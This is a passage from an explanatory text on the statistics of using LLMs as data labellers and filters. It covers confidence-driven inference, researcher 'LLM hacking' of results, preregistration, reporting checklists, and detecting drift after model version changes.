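Here Ĥᵢ is the LLM's label for item i, Hᵢ is the expert's, πᵢ is the probability of asking the expert, and ξᵢ is 1 if the expert labelled the item and 0 if not. The weight λ has the same role as in PPI++. An item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times if chosen, which makes up for similar items the experts didn't label. Without this weighting, the filter would look worse than it is, because the experts see mostly difficult items.

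Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on five quantities from social science, using GPT-4o and 500 human labels. The gain is the increase in effective sample size, so a gain of 30% means 500 labels were as informative as 650. The last column shows how often 90% intervals based on GPT-4o's labels alone contained the right answer.

| Quantity | Gain, labels chosen by confidence | Gain, labels chosen at random | LLM-only intervals that were right |
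|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Language in headlines about global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The method cut the number of human labels needed for a given accuracy by at least 25%. But in the last two rows, which most resemble estimating the share of good items in a pool, choosing items by confidence did little better than choosing them at random. The method also needs confidence scores that track accuracy, so it would be of little use with a filter that gives almost every item a confidence of High.

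A model's labels can agree relatively well with people's and still produce a wrong estimate. GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on the headlines than on the other texts, with a kappa of 0.57, but its labels alone gave an effect in the wrong direction.

### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied such wrong conclusions on a much larger scale. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether intentionally or not. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

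Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, compared with about 50% for the smallest models and 53% for random labels. These rates give equal weight to false findings and to missed or reversed ones. On one task, some labels scored 0.93 on a combined measure of precision and recall but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when most of the errors fall in one of the two groups being compared.

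Deliberate hacking was easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. The number of attempts explains part of this, since 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would yield at least one false positive 99% of the time. But even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false positive for 69.7% of these hypotheses. Someone building a filter could similarly try 20 rule sets and report only the one whose data gave the best benchmark score.

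The models behind these figures date from mid-2025 or earlier. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual significance threshold from the one based on human labels, which happens easily when a result is borderline. Conclusions based on a sample of 1,000 human labels and no LLM were also wrong about 20% of the time. Large effects can still appear when the model changes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an education experiment with several LLMs as graders, and the effect was positive with every model, though its size varied substantially.

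Baumann and colleagues also tested Confidence-Driven Inference. It reduced the rate of false findings to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but corrections of this kind raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using human labels alone worked better on average. This result seems to conflict with the gains that Gligorić and colleagues report, but their guarantee applies to large samples, and they warn that a poor choice of items can make the estimate worse than one based on human labels alone.

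One defence against p-hacking is to commit to a method before the model that will run it exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes publishing the full plan, then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Prompts and settings that produced a false result on one model failed to produce one on the next in about 73% of cases across 20 models. In a test the researchers had registered in advance, six of seven failed to do so.

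The evidence is weaker for one of their two tasks, in which models chose which of two days' meals had fewer calories. They counted a result as hacked if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. Random guessing would reach that level about 31% of the time, so a result produced by guessing would fail to repeat about 69% of the time. The other task, in which models had to recognise that old peer reviews were written by people, doesn't have this problem and gave a similar figure of 73.9%.

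### What a paper should report

Several fields already have checklists. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends publishing the prompts of any LLM used as a research tool, and points to a checklist called TRIPOD-LLM. A checklist completed for *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) also asks for the model's settings, the agreement between annotators and the data used to develop the prompts. For a data filter, the most important items are these:

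| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The full rule set, with examples | It defines what "good" means in the dataset |
| The exact model version and settings | Another version may select different items |
| How builders split the labelled items | Agreement is too high on items that shaped the rules or the threshold |
| Counts of right and wrong verdicts for good and bad items separately | Overall agreement can hide a filter that keeps most bad items, and readers need the counts to correct the share accepted |
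| Coverage | A filter can look accurate by giving confident verdicts only on easy items |
| What happened to uncertain items | Discarding them changes the mix of the dataset |
| Every model and rule set tried | The best of many attempts may owe its score to luck |

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that changes such as rewording a prompt or switching models shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers who replace human annotators with several models also check a sample against human experts, even when the models agree.

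Builders should also publish the verdicts and the expert labels themselves. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) points out that companies regularly retire their models, after which nobody can rerun the filter.

### When to recalibrate

A new model version is the clearest reason to test a filter again. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning proposals. Depending on the model, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% changed between versions. Some of this turnover would occur between two runs of the same version, because the settings allowed randomness. But one new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote a different, relevant explanation for each proposal, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the fault.

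Zhang and Yang recommend responding to a new model version according to how it changes the scores. If all the scores move by a similar amount, builders can adjust for the shift. If the order of the items changes, they have to rescore everything with the new version. If the new version gives most items the same score, they shouldn't use it for that task. About 200 calls on a fixed set of test items were enough to distinguish these cases.

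Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that each of the five version changes in a study of essay grading made the grader stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes. Accept-or-reject verdicts carry less information than scores, so a filter needs a larger test set. If a new version changes 5% of verdicts, a set of 20 items will show no changed verdicts 36% of the time, while a set of 100 will almost always show at least one.

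The filter can also become less accurate while the model stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and traces it to changes in the items under review. It found that repeatedly recalibrating the prompt could restore performance, though the best timing depended on the model and the cost. To tell whether the filter or the data has changed, *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends a fixed set of items with human labels that never change. If the filter's verdicts on that set change, the filter has changed. If they stay the same but its acceptance rate on new items rises from, say, 40% to 55%, the data has probably changed.

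Stable verdicts on old items don't show that the filter is accurate on new ones, and confidence scores adjusted for one domain can mislead in another, so a new source needs fresh expert labels. If builders still collect data from the old source, they should keep some of its items in the test too. AutoRefine's revised rules, for example, did better on recent code changes but worse on older ones.

A new purpose may require only a new threshold. Suppose a team filters web pages for general training and later wants to build a benchmark from the same pool. If the definition of "good" hasn't changed, the team can use its existing labels to choose a stricter threshold, then check it on a fresh sample. If the benchmark also requires every answer to cite a source, experts have to label the items again, because some that were good under the old rules are now bad.
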